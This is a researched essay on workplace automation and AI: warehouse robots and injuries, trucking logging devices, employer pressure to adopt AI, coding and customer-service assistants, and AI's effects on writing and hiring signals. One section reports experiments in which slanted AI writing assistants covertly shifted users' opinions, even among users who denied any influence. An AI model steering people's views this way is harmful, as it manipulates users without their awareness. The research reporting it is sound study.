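Robots spare workers a lot of walking and lifting, but they can also bring the next shelf before a picker has had time to rest. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study that separates these two effects reasonably well, using injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made people miss days of work, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The increase was sharpest in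 busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

Whether a robotic centre has more injuries overall than a conventional one depends on the conventional centre's mix of severe and lesser injuries. If a conventional centre had four of each per 100 workers, a robotic one would have about 2.4 severe and 7.1 lesser injuries, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. The total would fall only if the conventional centre had nearly twice as many severe injuries as lesser ones. The total also gives both kinds equal weight, although many people would accept a few more strained wrists to avoid a crushed foot.

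Other comparisons conflict. In 2020 Engadget reported an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which found that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, and of injuries that led to lost time. The sites also differ in size, products and staff, so simple averages can mislead. Amazon's figures cover a later period, when it may have fixed some early problems.

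In the study of 141 centres, an injury counts as non-severe if the worker misses no days, as when a picker with a bad shoulder moves to lighter work. A warehouse with more light jobs could therefore record fewer severe injuries even if people were hurt just as badly.

### Injury rates up to 2026

Amazon reports that the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses fell by 39% in the six years to 2025 and by 16% in 2025 alone. The rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 79% over the six years but didn't change in 2025. Strains and sprains still make up more than half of all recordable injuries.

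Some of the improvement may come from software. In its reply to the committee, Amazon said that its programs direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%.

The lost-time rate alone understates injuries because it leaves out injured people who move to lighter work. The Nation (2024) reported figures from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, that put the rate of injuries that led to lighter work at 5.1 per 100 workers at Amazon and 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. An Amazon representative called the reporting categories subjective and said competitors report their injuries under different codes.

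Amazon also still has a higher rate of serious injuries than its competitors. It employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024 and accounted for 56% of the industry's serious injuries, according to *'Get back to work'*, a news item from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. That is about twice as many per worker as in the rest of the industry. Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 staff, because the buildings it includes in the comparison have an average of 1,400 workers each.

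In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) puts the 2024 rate at more than 80% above that goal. A further 16% fall in 2025 would have left it roughly 50% above the goal.

Amazon's current safety policy, "Safe to Go", encourages employees to slow down or stop if something doesn't feel right. How much this helps a worker with a target depends largely on whether managers excuse the lost minutes. Jacobin's *Pregnant Workers Say Amazon Is Violating Their Rights* (2026) reports a class-action lawsuit on behalf of pregnant employees, many of whom say managers refused them extra toilet breaks, chairs and relief from strenuous work. In New York, workers who say Amazon ignored state safety laws have won a state investigation into their warehouse, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon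 Accountable*.

### The measurement, the target or the penalty

The harm could come from measuring people, asking too much of them or punishing them when they fall short, and each would call for a different remedy. If the target were 250 items an hour, the picker who lost 42 minutes to toilet trips and a jammed shelf would be fast enough at 277, but she would still have to explain her idle time. If Amazon kept measuring her rate and idle time but stopped issuing warnings, she could go to the toilet without worrying. If it stopped recording short gaps, managers would have no record of them to ask her about.

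In 2021 Soteria tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state, where pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Average output first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that Amazon measured these workers any less, so the improvement probably came from less repetition rather than less measurement. The trial covered only one warehouse for about three months, though, and injury numbers at a single site can change a lot by chance.

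The penalty for slow work probably matters as well. Workers told the committee that fear of a warning made them rush, and Soteria's team suspected the same after analysing the 2020 pause. But Amazon had stopped monitoring rates at about the same time, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of the measurement. Managers also gave more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety once they couldn't give them for speed. A company that removes one penalty may therefore need to check that another hasn't replaced it.

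The case for measurement as a cause of injury is the weakest, although being watched all day can be unpleasant in itself. Managers who use scan counts to find slow workers could also use them to see who needs a rest, as Elderwand intended. A ban on counting would make it harder to enforce a safe limit or prove that a target was too high. *Unfulfilled* (2025), a survey of more than 1,500 workers at one American retailer, found that the quality of the same job varied between warehouses using robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Technology can therefore affect job quality within a single company, but robots and carts differ in much more than how closely they track people.

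A better test would keep the scanners and targets at a group of warehouses but suspend speed warnings at a randomly chosen half of them. A second trial could lower the targets and keep the warnings. Until someone runs such trials, it makes sense to start with the target and the penalty, as some American states have done by legally requiring warehouse employers to disclose both.

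## How an optional assistant becomes a requirement

Most office workers first use an AI assistant as a convenience. It can become a requirement in four steps: the employer offers the tool, its use leaves records, someone compares the records, and the employer uses the comparison in targets, performance reviews or hiring. Each step needs its own cause, so the process can stop at any of them.

Suppose an insurance company gives 200 employees an assistant that drafts letters. They log in with company accounts and the supplier charges by use, which creates records of who uses it and how much. Nobody looks at these records until a large bill arrives. The finance director asks who uses the assistant, and a manager finds that one team uses it five times as much as another. The company might cancel some licences. But if the manager has promised her boss savings, she may ask the team that uses it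 less to catch up, and mention their usage in their performance reviews.

| Step | What makes it happen | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer offers the assistant | A low price, or a bundle with existing software | Privacy or security rules |
| Its use leaves records | Company accounts and charges by use | Private accounts, or a supplier that keeps only totals |
| Someone compares the records | A large bill, or a promise to show results | The lack of a common measure, or an agreement with staff |
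| The comparison enters targets, reviews or hiring | Pressure from above on a manager who can reward or dismiss people | Law, contracts, or doubts about the measure |

Even a careful consent system may leave some pressure to agree. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It could read shared chats and documents, schedule meetings and file bug reports. Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined, and anyone could hide a message from it by adding a tag. But if a team can't use the agent until everyone signs, anyone who hesitates keeps the whole team waiting.

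### Logging devices in American trucks

American law limits how long truck drivers may work before they rest. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. Many of the largest trucking companies installed these devices years before anyone required them.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the industry's safety regulator, then made electronic logging devices compulsory for most carriers. Its 2015 rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, set a deadline of 18 December 2017. FMCSA expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, but it attributed about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion in expected annual benefits to less paperwork and only about $0.6 billion to fewer crashes.

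A federal court had struck down an earlier version of the rule in 2011, and the new one included protections against harassment. Carriers may not use the devices to push drivers into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or exhausted. Drivers must be able to mute messages while they rest in the cab, and neither they nor the company can overwrite the original record. These protections don't stop a company from using the same equipment to compare its drivers' fuel use.

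In *Data Driven* (2022), the sociologist Karen Levy examined what companies did with this opportunity. In an interview with Phenomenal World (*Cyborg Trucking*, 2022), she described the government's fairly limited monitoring as a scaffold for much more extensive monitoring by employers. Once a carrier had paid for the devices, it could also use them to track fuel, braking and speed at little extra cost. Some carriers added cameras that monitor drivers' faces for fluttering eyelids.

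Carriers combine these data in fleet management systems, which show dispatchers where each truck is and how its driver is performing. Dispatchers can use these systems to compare drivers, or to dispute a driver's account of the road or of how tired she is. Many truckers told Levy that the monitors made them feel like criminals or children. Experienced drivers objected most, having driven safely for years without them.

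In trucking, the law required the device, and employers turned it into a management tool because that served their own interests. Strict monitoring doesn't always serve those interests, though. Levy found that companies sometimes encouraged drivers to break the hours rules so that freight would arrive sooner.

### Did the devices make trucking safer?

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared carriers before and after the mandate. It used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Like the Danish study of pay and hours, it used difference-in-differences. The comparison group was eight large carriers for which the mandate changed little, because they already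 had the devices.

After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' crashes, and may have risen. Scott and colleagues call the shift in violations offence displacement, a criminology term for when people commit fewer monitored offences and more of other kinds.

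Drivers may speed more with the device because they can no longer leave delays out of their logs. American truckers may generally drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and many earn more the further they drive. Suppose a driver spends the first five hours waiting for a warehouse to load her truck. In a paper logbook, she could have recorded a later start. With the device, she has at most nine hours left, enough for 540 miles at 60 miles an hour or 630 at 70. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that the rise in speeding suggested drivers were rushing to finish their loads in a "hard window".

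The evidence on hours is stronger than the evidence on crashes. Crashes are rarer than violations and have many causes, and small carriers differ from large ones in more than their logging devices. If small carriers took on more urgent loads in 2018, their drivers might have sped up anyway. Raw crash totals are even less informative. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report* gives weekly averages of 1,717 truck accidents before the mandate, 1,912 during the first months of lenient enforcement and 1,703 after that, but the lenient period fell in winter, when roads are worse.

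The US Department of Transportation also concluded that other changes make it hard to isolate the mandate's effect on safety, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but both figures were recorded after the mandate began. The safest conclusion is that the devices improved what they measured, but that nobody has clearly shown the expected fall in crashes.

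Some companies still look for ways around the requirement. In November 2026, FMCSA removed 133 devices from its registered list in a crackdown on illegal ones, the most it had ever removed at once (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) has asked the Senate to repeal the mandate and wants Congress to end the exemption that denies truckers a legal right to overtime pay. Levy also supports pay reform, because drivers who earn a decent wage for all their work have less reason to overwork. A driver paid for five hours at the warehouse would have less need to make up the time on the road.

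### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The tools' logs recorded how many lines of code the AI wrote for each developer each month and, for the main tool, what its use cost. The company could therefore compare developers on a common measure, although its public target applied to engineers as a whole.

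Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Yet the order itself seems to have had little direct effect, since output rose by only about 10% around the date of the email. The gains came mainly after each developer started using AI, with output rising about 12% at first and then further as they used it more. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level raised a developer's output by 46%. Company-wide changes account for much of the rest of the increase.

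The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Productive developers may use more AI because they have more code to write. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These findings are good evidence that the increase wasn't just a result of how the work was counted, though they don't measure how valuable the extra code was.

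Much of the extra work fell to the colleagues who reviewed the code. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so quality had not obviously collapsed, but that check can miss faults that appear months later. A manager who looked only at merged pull requests would have missed the strain on reviewers.

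Some people could apparently work under this target without adopting the tools. In the main analysis, 113 of 564 developers had no recorded use of either AI tool, though some of them may have left before the tools arrived. Other employers allowed less choice. He and colleagues note that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. To enforce such a rule, a company needs only a record of who has used the tool.

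### Pressure, pretence and secrecy

*Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that bosses now treat AI use as a matter for appraisals. Younger staff feel the most pressure to use AI in their roles. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals reported such pressure.

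Much of this pressure may exist without a written rule. Most companies still had no official AI policy in the third quarter of 2026, according to a survey SurveyMonkey (2026) conducted with the broadcaster CNBC. A quarter of workers who used AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. If enough people do this, asking a colleague first may start to seem inconsiderate, and workers may be expected to use AI even if no manager requires it. But 35% of workers thought junior staff shouldn't be allowed to use AI at all, so a new employee may be criticized whether or not they use it.

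*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that some employees respond by exaggerating how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. In another survey, reported by Macao News, about 16% of workers sometimes pretended to use AI, partly because of pressure from their bosses. A third said that learning, using and checking it took as long as doing the work themselves, although 84% felt more productive with it.

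Employees seem to have largely stopped faking expertise in AI, according to a WalkMe survey described in *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). WalkMe's chief executive attributed the change to unearned confidence rather than progress. WalkMe sells software that helps employees use other software, so it would benefit if employers thought their staff needed help.

Other workers hide their AI use instead of exaggerating it. Nearly a third of AI users conceal it from their employers, according to TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’*. Workers may exaggerate because they fear a poor appraisal, or hide the hours saved because they fear a higher target. Employers who rely on what staff report can therefore badly misjudge what the tool does, which gives them a reason to check the logs instead.

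Surveys of AI use don't show how many employers have software for making such comparisons. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025) and found that about 90% of American firms used at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The OECD's definition is broad enough to include a program that assigns shifts, so these figures don't mean that nine in ten American firms rank their employees. Japanese companies can buy much the same software as American ones, so the gap suggests that the availability of tools doesn't determine how employers manage people.

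### Who gains in customer service

A new employee may have good reason to welcome an assistant, even a required one. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could ignore. Agents with access to it solved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained the most, and agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and their work got slightly worse.

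*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast in an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The 5,940 agents in the experiment had less than a year's experience and handled after-sales problems such as refunds and returns. For four weeks in early 2024, about half, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send its text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

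The benefits were small on average. Agents with access identified the problem 8% sooner, which saved about three seconds, and finished the chat 1% sooner. Customers' average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The assistant could help an agent explain the refund rules more smoothly, but it couldn't authorise a refund the rules forbade.

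The effects varied widely around the average. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, access raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 6%. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem rose by almost one percentage point. A comparison with equally good agents who had no access should allow for the fact that people with unusually high ratings in one month tend to score lower the next anyway.

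Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handled several chats at once, and when the top fifth used the assistant, they spent more time away from each customer, mostly on other customers' chats. They also replied more slowly in the later stages. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the fall in ratings, because the researchers didn't control how agents divided their attention.

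Requiring all agents to use the assistant equally would suit the Alibaba agents in the experiment badly. The lowest-rated fifth used it in 39% of their chats, and the highest-rated fifth in 18%. A manager who ranked agents by AI use would therefore put many of the weakest at the top, and might push the best to use a tool that had made their service worse. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended. Whether this helped the best agents would depend partly on whether they could still ignore its suggestions.

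### When a score replaces the aim

With both the developers' target and a ranking by AI use, people may raise the number without doing better work. Goodhart's law describes this risk: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with a deeper change, in which people come to care about the number itself.

In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes a person with a rich aim that is hard to put into words. She enters a setting that offers a simpler version of it, usually a number, which comes to dominate her decisions. One of his examples is a fitness tracker that counts steps. A woman who bought it to become healthier might give up swimming because swimming adds no steps. Nguyen argues that their clarity gives such numbers an advantage, both when people reason privately and when they justify themselves to others. The danger is that people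 adopt values that an institution designed for its own purposes instead of working out what matters to them.

Value capture is different from responding to an incentive. Suppose a support agent wants to solve customers' problems, and her employer starts scoring her speed. If she hurries because she needs a bonus, but regrets having no time for a confused customer, she is responding to an incentive and her aim hasn't changed. It becomes value capture if she comes to think a good day is a fast one, because the score has then replaced her original aim.

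The main objection is that people often know that a score is not the same as good work. Workers who pretend to use AI don't confuse the two, and neither did the Uber drivers who parked among other drivers' cars to avoid requests while collecting an hourly guarantee. People can also learn from a score. A customer service agent who sees that her customers often return with the same problem may realise that she has been explaining the solution badly.

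The objection limits how far Nguyen's idea applies, but scores can still do harm. A trucker can know that miles aren't the same as safe driving and still speed because she needs the money. A different pay system might change her behaviour quickly, but it would have less effect on someone who had come to see miles as the measure of a good driver.

Work records rarely show whether an agent works fast reluctantly or has made speed their own aim, since both kinds of agent finish their chats quickly. A call centre could find out more by hiding the speed score for a few months and no longer basing pay on it. The reluctant agents would probably start taking more time over difficult problems, while the others would keep rushing.

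## How AI-written messages change language and manners

An assistant that drafts messages can influence how people write as well as how fast they work. Because millions of people see suggestions from the same few models, a phrase that one model suggests often can spread widely without anyone intending it. Drafting tools can also change what readers conclude from a message, since a long, careful letter used to show that someone had spent time on it.

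### How a suggestion gets into a sentence

Tapping a suggested word takes less effort than typing one. The suggestion also becomes the writer's starting point, and she departs from it only if she has a reason. Suggestions tend to be common words because the software offers whatever is most likely to come next. Someone about to type "red bus" may see "bus", tap it and leave out the colour.

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, studied how word suggestions affect writing by asking 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed suggestions for the rest only when the software rated them likely to be correct. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions containing fewer words that the software would not have predicted.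 For a picture of a baseball game, they tended to write "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player".

The researchers counted a word as predictable if the software would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, even when the keyboard showed no suggestions. This let them compare wording regardless of how people entered it. Suggestions also made typing faster, though less so for quick typists. In a doctoral thesis, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words, and that suggesting phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positively. However, captions for a researcher's photographs matter little to the people writing them, and people may choose their words more carefully when writing to a friend.

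Suggested replies supply the whole message. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 291 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a chat app. The app offered both people in each pair either positive replies, negative replies, Google's standard replies or none. Conversations with negative suggestions had a more negative tone than those with positive or standard ones. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, so the tone of people's own sentences had hardly changed.

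A person can still pick up the tone from a partner. In another experiment by the same team, people whose partners sent more suggested replies wrote more positive messages themselves, even excluding any suggestions they had tapped. People may answer a cheerful message cheerfully whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Common phrasing is not common to everyone

The phrase an AI model predicts as most likely may come more naturally to an American writer than to an Indian one. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group got suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first food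 it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

One Indian who wrote unaided about Diwali, the festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who wrote with AI suggestions, praised the lights and sweets, the family gatherings and the warmth. An unaided writer described cooking biryani, a rice dish, in the Malabar style with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Someone writing with suggestions described biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The assisted texts contained nothing false, but someone who had never been to India could have written much of them.

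To measure such changes, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then scored pairs of texts by how closely their lists matched in direction, with 1 as the highest score. The average score for a text by an Indian and one by an American on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved towards the Indians'.

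The leave email is the clearest sign that style changed as well as subject matter, because people had little reason to mention food or festivals in it. A statistical model correctly predicted the writer's country from these emails 83% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 60% of the time when they wrote with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right 55% of the time for the group with suggestions.

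People's choice of topics changed less. Five of the 36 Indians with suggestions picked Christmas, almost the same share as the three of 24 without. Three Indians with suggestions wrote about sushi and none without did, but those numbers are too small to mean much. The similarity scores are also less certain than the reported statistics imply, because Agarwal and colleagues treated thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations although only 118 people wrote them.

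### Opinions that come with the wording

People who write with an AI assistant may adopt the opinions it suggests. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set to argue for one side. They were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Their answers to a survey afterwards also leaned towards the assistant's side.

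Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others then ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some first read a list of arguments for testing, and some got AI suggestions in favour of it as they typed. On a five-point scale, those who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. That is about half the distance from "neutral" to "somewhat agree". Reading the list had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions shifted their views.

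In the second experiment, researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its position, and those without one did not. Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the slant before they wrote, or telling them immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

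These experiments are strong evidence that a slanted assistant can change what people say they think, but they don't show how slanted ordinary assistants are. Many everyday tasks, such as rescheduling an appointment, also give an assistant little chance to affect someone's political views. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, and someone who has just argued for standardised tests may tick "agree" to be consistent, then return to their old view within days.

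### From the screen into speech

People can send AI-written emails containing words they don't otherwise use, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether their vocabulary has changed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT favours by asking OpenAI's models to polish texts written by people. "Delve" ranked near the top, along with "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous". The researchers then looked for these words in podcasts, and a later version of the study covers 824,634 episodes of mostly spontaneous conversation.

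Researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, which combined other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects it was only 9% above, and in sports podcasts it was slightly below. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

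Use of "delve" then fell, and by the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then, newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Speakers may have started to avoid it, which would mean people can reverse this kind of drift once they notice it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

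An experiment with 496 native English speakers suggests how a chatbot's word choices spread to its users. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that might say "mug" to one person and "cup" to another. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

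People copy each other's words about as much as they copy an AI's, so this is an ordinary habit with a new source. The experiment lasted minutes, and the podcast data can't show whether a speaker got "delve" from ChatGPT or from another guest. Someone who now says "delve into" instead of "look into" may still hold the same values and opinions as before.

### Why a careful letter meant something

Readers use a message to judge its sender as well as to learn what it says. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that others can't observe directly. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because it is harder for some people to send than for others.

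Suppose a cover letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of getting $100 of work by five percentage points. Sending it is then worth $5 to her. A capable programmer quickly understands the job and can write the letter in $3 worth of time, while a weak one would need $8 worth. Only the capable programmer will bother:

cost to the capable applicant < gain in chance × pay < cost to the weak applicant

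$3 < 0.05 × $100 < $8

An employer may not care about cover letters themselves, but can use tailored ones to tell a capable programmer from a less capable applicant. If an AI assistant can write a tailored letter for a few cents, both applicants will send one and the employer will learn nothing from it. The capable programmer still can't safely stop sending tailored letters, because a generic one may now look careless.

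The same reasoning applies to an apology or a condolence letter, where the sender partly wants to show that they took time to write it. Job applications are easier to study because researchers can see what the employer did next.

### Cover letters before and after AI

An employer on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for short online jobs, may get about 60 applications within a few minutes, according to *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business). Each application contains a price and a short letter. For *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score more than 1.6 million coding job applications on a scale from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the letter addressed the specific job.

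Before AI drafting tools became common, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. By spring 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut. The drop per point was even larger, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. Each extra point was worth about $9.20 before and $3.30 after, a drop of nearly two thirds.

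The rest of the evidence fits the signalling argument. Before AI, applicants who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job if hired. Once AI was available, a well-tailored letter no longer predicted that the applicant would complete the job. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less time. Employers had been looking for attention to the job rather than polish, since clear English and a professional tone made no detectable difference to whom they chose.

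Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Real letters, however, have kept some of their value.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the launch of the website's AI tool in April 2023. The tool let paying members generate a letter matched to the job post with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The paper measures tailoring by counting the keywords that letters shared with job posts in 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs.

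Before the AI writing tool launched, tailoring a letter more closely by one standard deviation raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by about half a percentage point, from a base of roughly 7%. After the launch, this link weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead. Others presumably wrote their own letters, and their effort helped them less because employers could no longer recognise it.

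Employers relied more on reputation scores, and the link between an applicant's score and being contacted grew 22% stronger. That favours people with a long record of reviews over newcomers, who could once make up for a lack of reviews with a thoughtful letter. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring in letters more than those who had not, perhaps because they remembered what earlier letters looked like.

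The website's tool can't be the only cause, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and employers were hearing about AI from many other sources. Cui and colleagues also found no change in the number of people hired, their pay or the share of jobs completed over the next five months. Employers may have relied on other information instead, or the harm may take longer to appear.

In a controlled experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators judged people's expertise from written pitches. When candidates could use AI, the pitches got better but more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. Their demand for more expensive evidence, such as background checks, rose by 6% to 9%. In another controlled experiment, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but got them no more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages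 that recruiters don't care much about.

### Suspected of using AI

Colleagues and friends also form opinions of people who seem to let software write for them. In their other experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues had 219 pairs of people chat for about seven minutes, and randomly chose who could use suggested replies. People who could use them sent 10% more messages per minute. Afterwards, everyone rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used suggestions.

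The more people suspected their partner of using suggested replies, the less cooperative and friendly they found that partner. But they gave warmer ratings to partners who actually sent more suggested replies, probably because the suggestions were so positive. Suspicion and actual use were only weakly correlated (0.22), so people often suspected the wrong partner.

The good effect of actually using AI suggestions is the more reliable finding, because access to them was randomly assigned. The bad effect of suspicion is only a correlation, and people may suspect a partner of using AI because the partner already seems cold. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no effect of AI on how people see text messages. We can also learn little about friends from a short chat between strangers, because friends know each other's style and may feel hurt when it suddenly changes.

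### When the reader does the work

"Workslop" is a recent word for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the thinking to whoever receives it. Suppose a manager uses an assistant to write a ten-page proposal in ten minutes instead of an hour, and six colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes trying to find out what it recommends. The manager saves 50 minutes, but the colleagues lose 90 in total. A survey of the manager's time savings would record only the 50 minutes saved.

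A message's length used to be some sign that it was worth reading, because few people would spend a day writing something they thought pointless. Now that AI can write long messages quickly, readers need another way to decide what deserves their attention. Code reviewers at the software company that ordered its developers to double their output had a similar problem, although the code wasn't obviously worse.

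Manners around asking colleagues questions are changing too. The CNBC survey found that some workers now tell colleagues to ask AI first. This spares experts from explaining the same spreadsheet every week, and new employees can ask basic questions without embarrassment. But when newcomers ask a colleague, the colleague also learns what they are struggling with, and the two sometimes become friends. Most of the frequent AI users in Gallup's survey reported no change in collaboration, so there is little sign so far that workers are generally withdrawing from colleagues.

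### People who find writing hard

For someone working in a second language, help with wording can matter much more than a slightly more standard style. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions cut the average time to write a text from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. The Indians took more of their final text from the assistant (53% against 42%), but they also had to correct its suggestions slightly more often, so each suggestion they accepted saved them less time.

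Drafting tools can also narrow gaps between writers. On Freelancer.com, the people who had written the most generic letters improved the most after getting the AI tool. The tool may also have brought its users somewhat more replies from employers, though Cui and colleagues consider that result fragile. Narrowing these gaps makes letters less informative for employers, but it also gives a good programmer with poor English a better chance of getting past the first reading.

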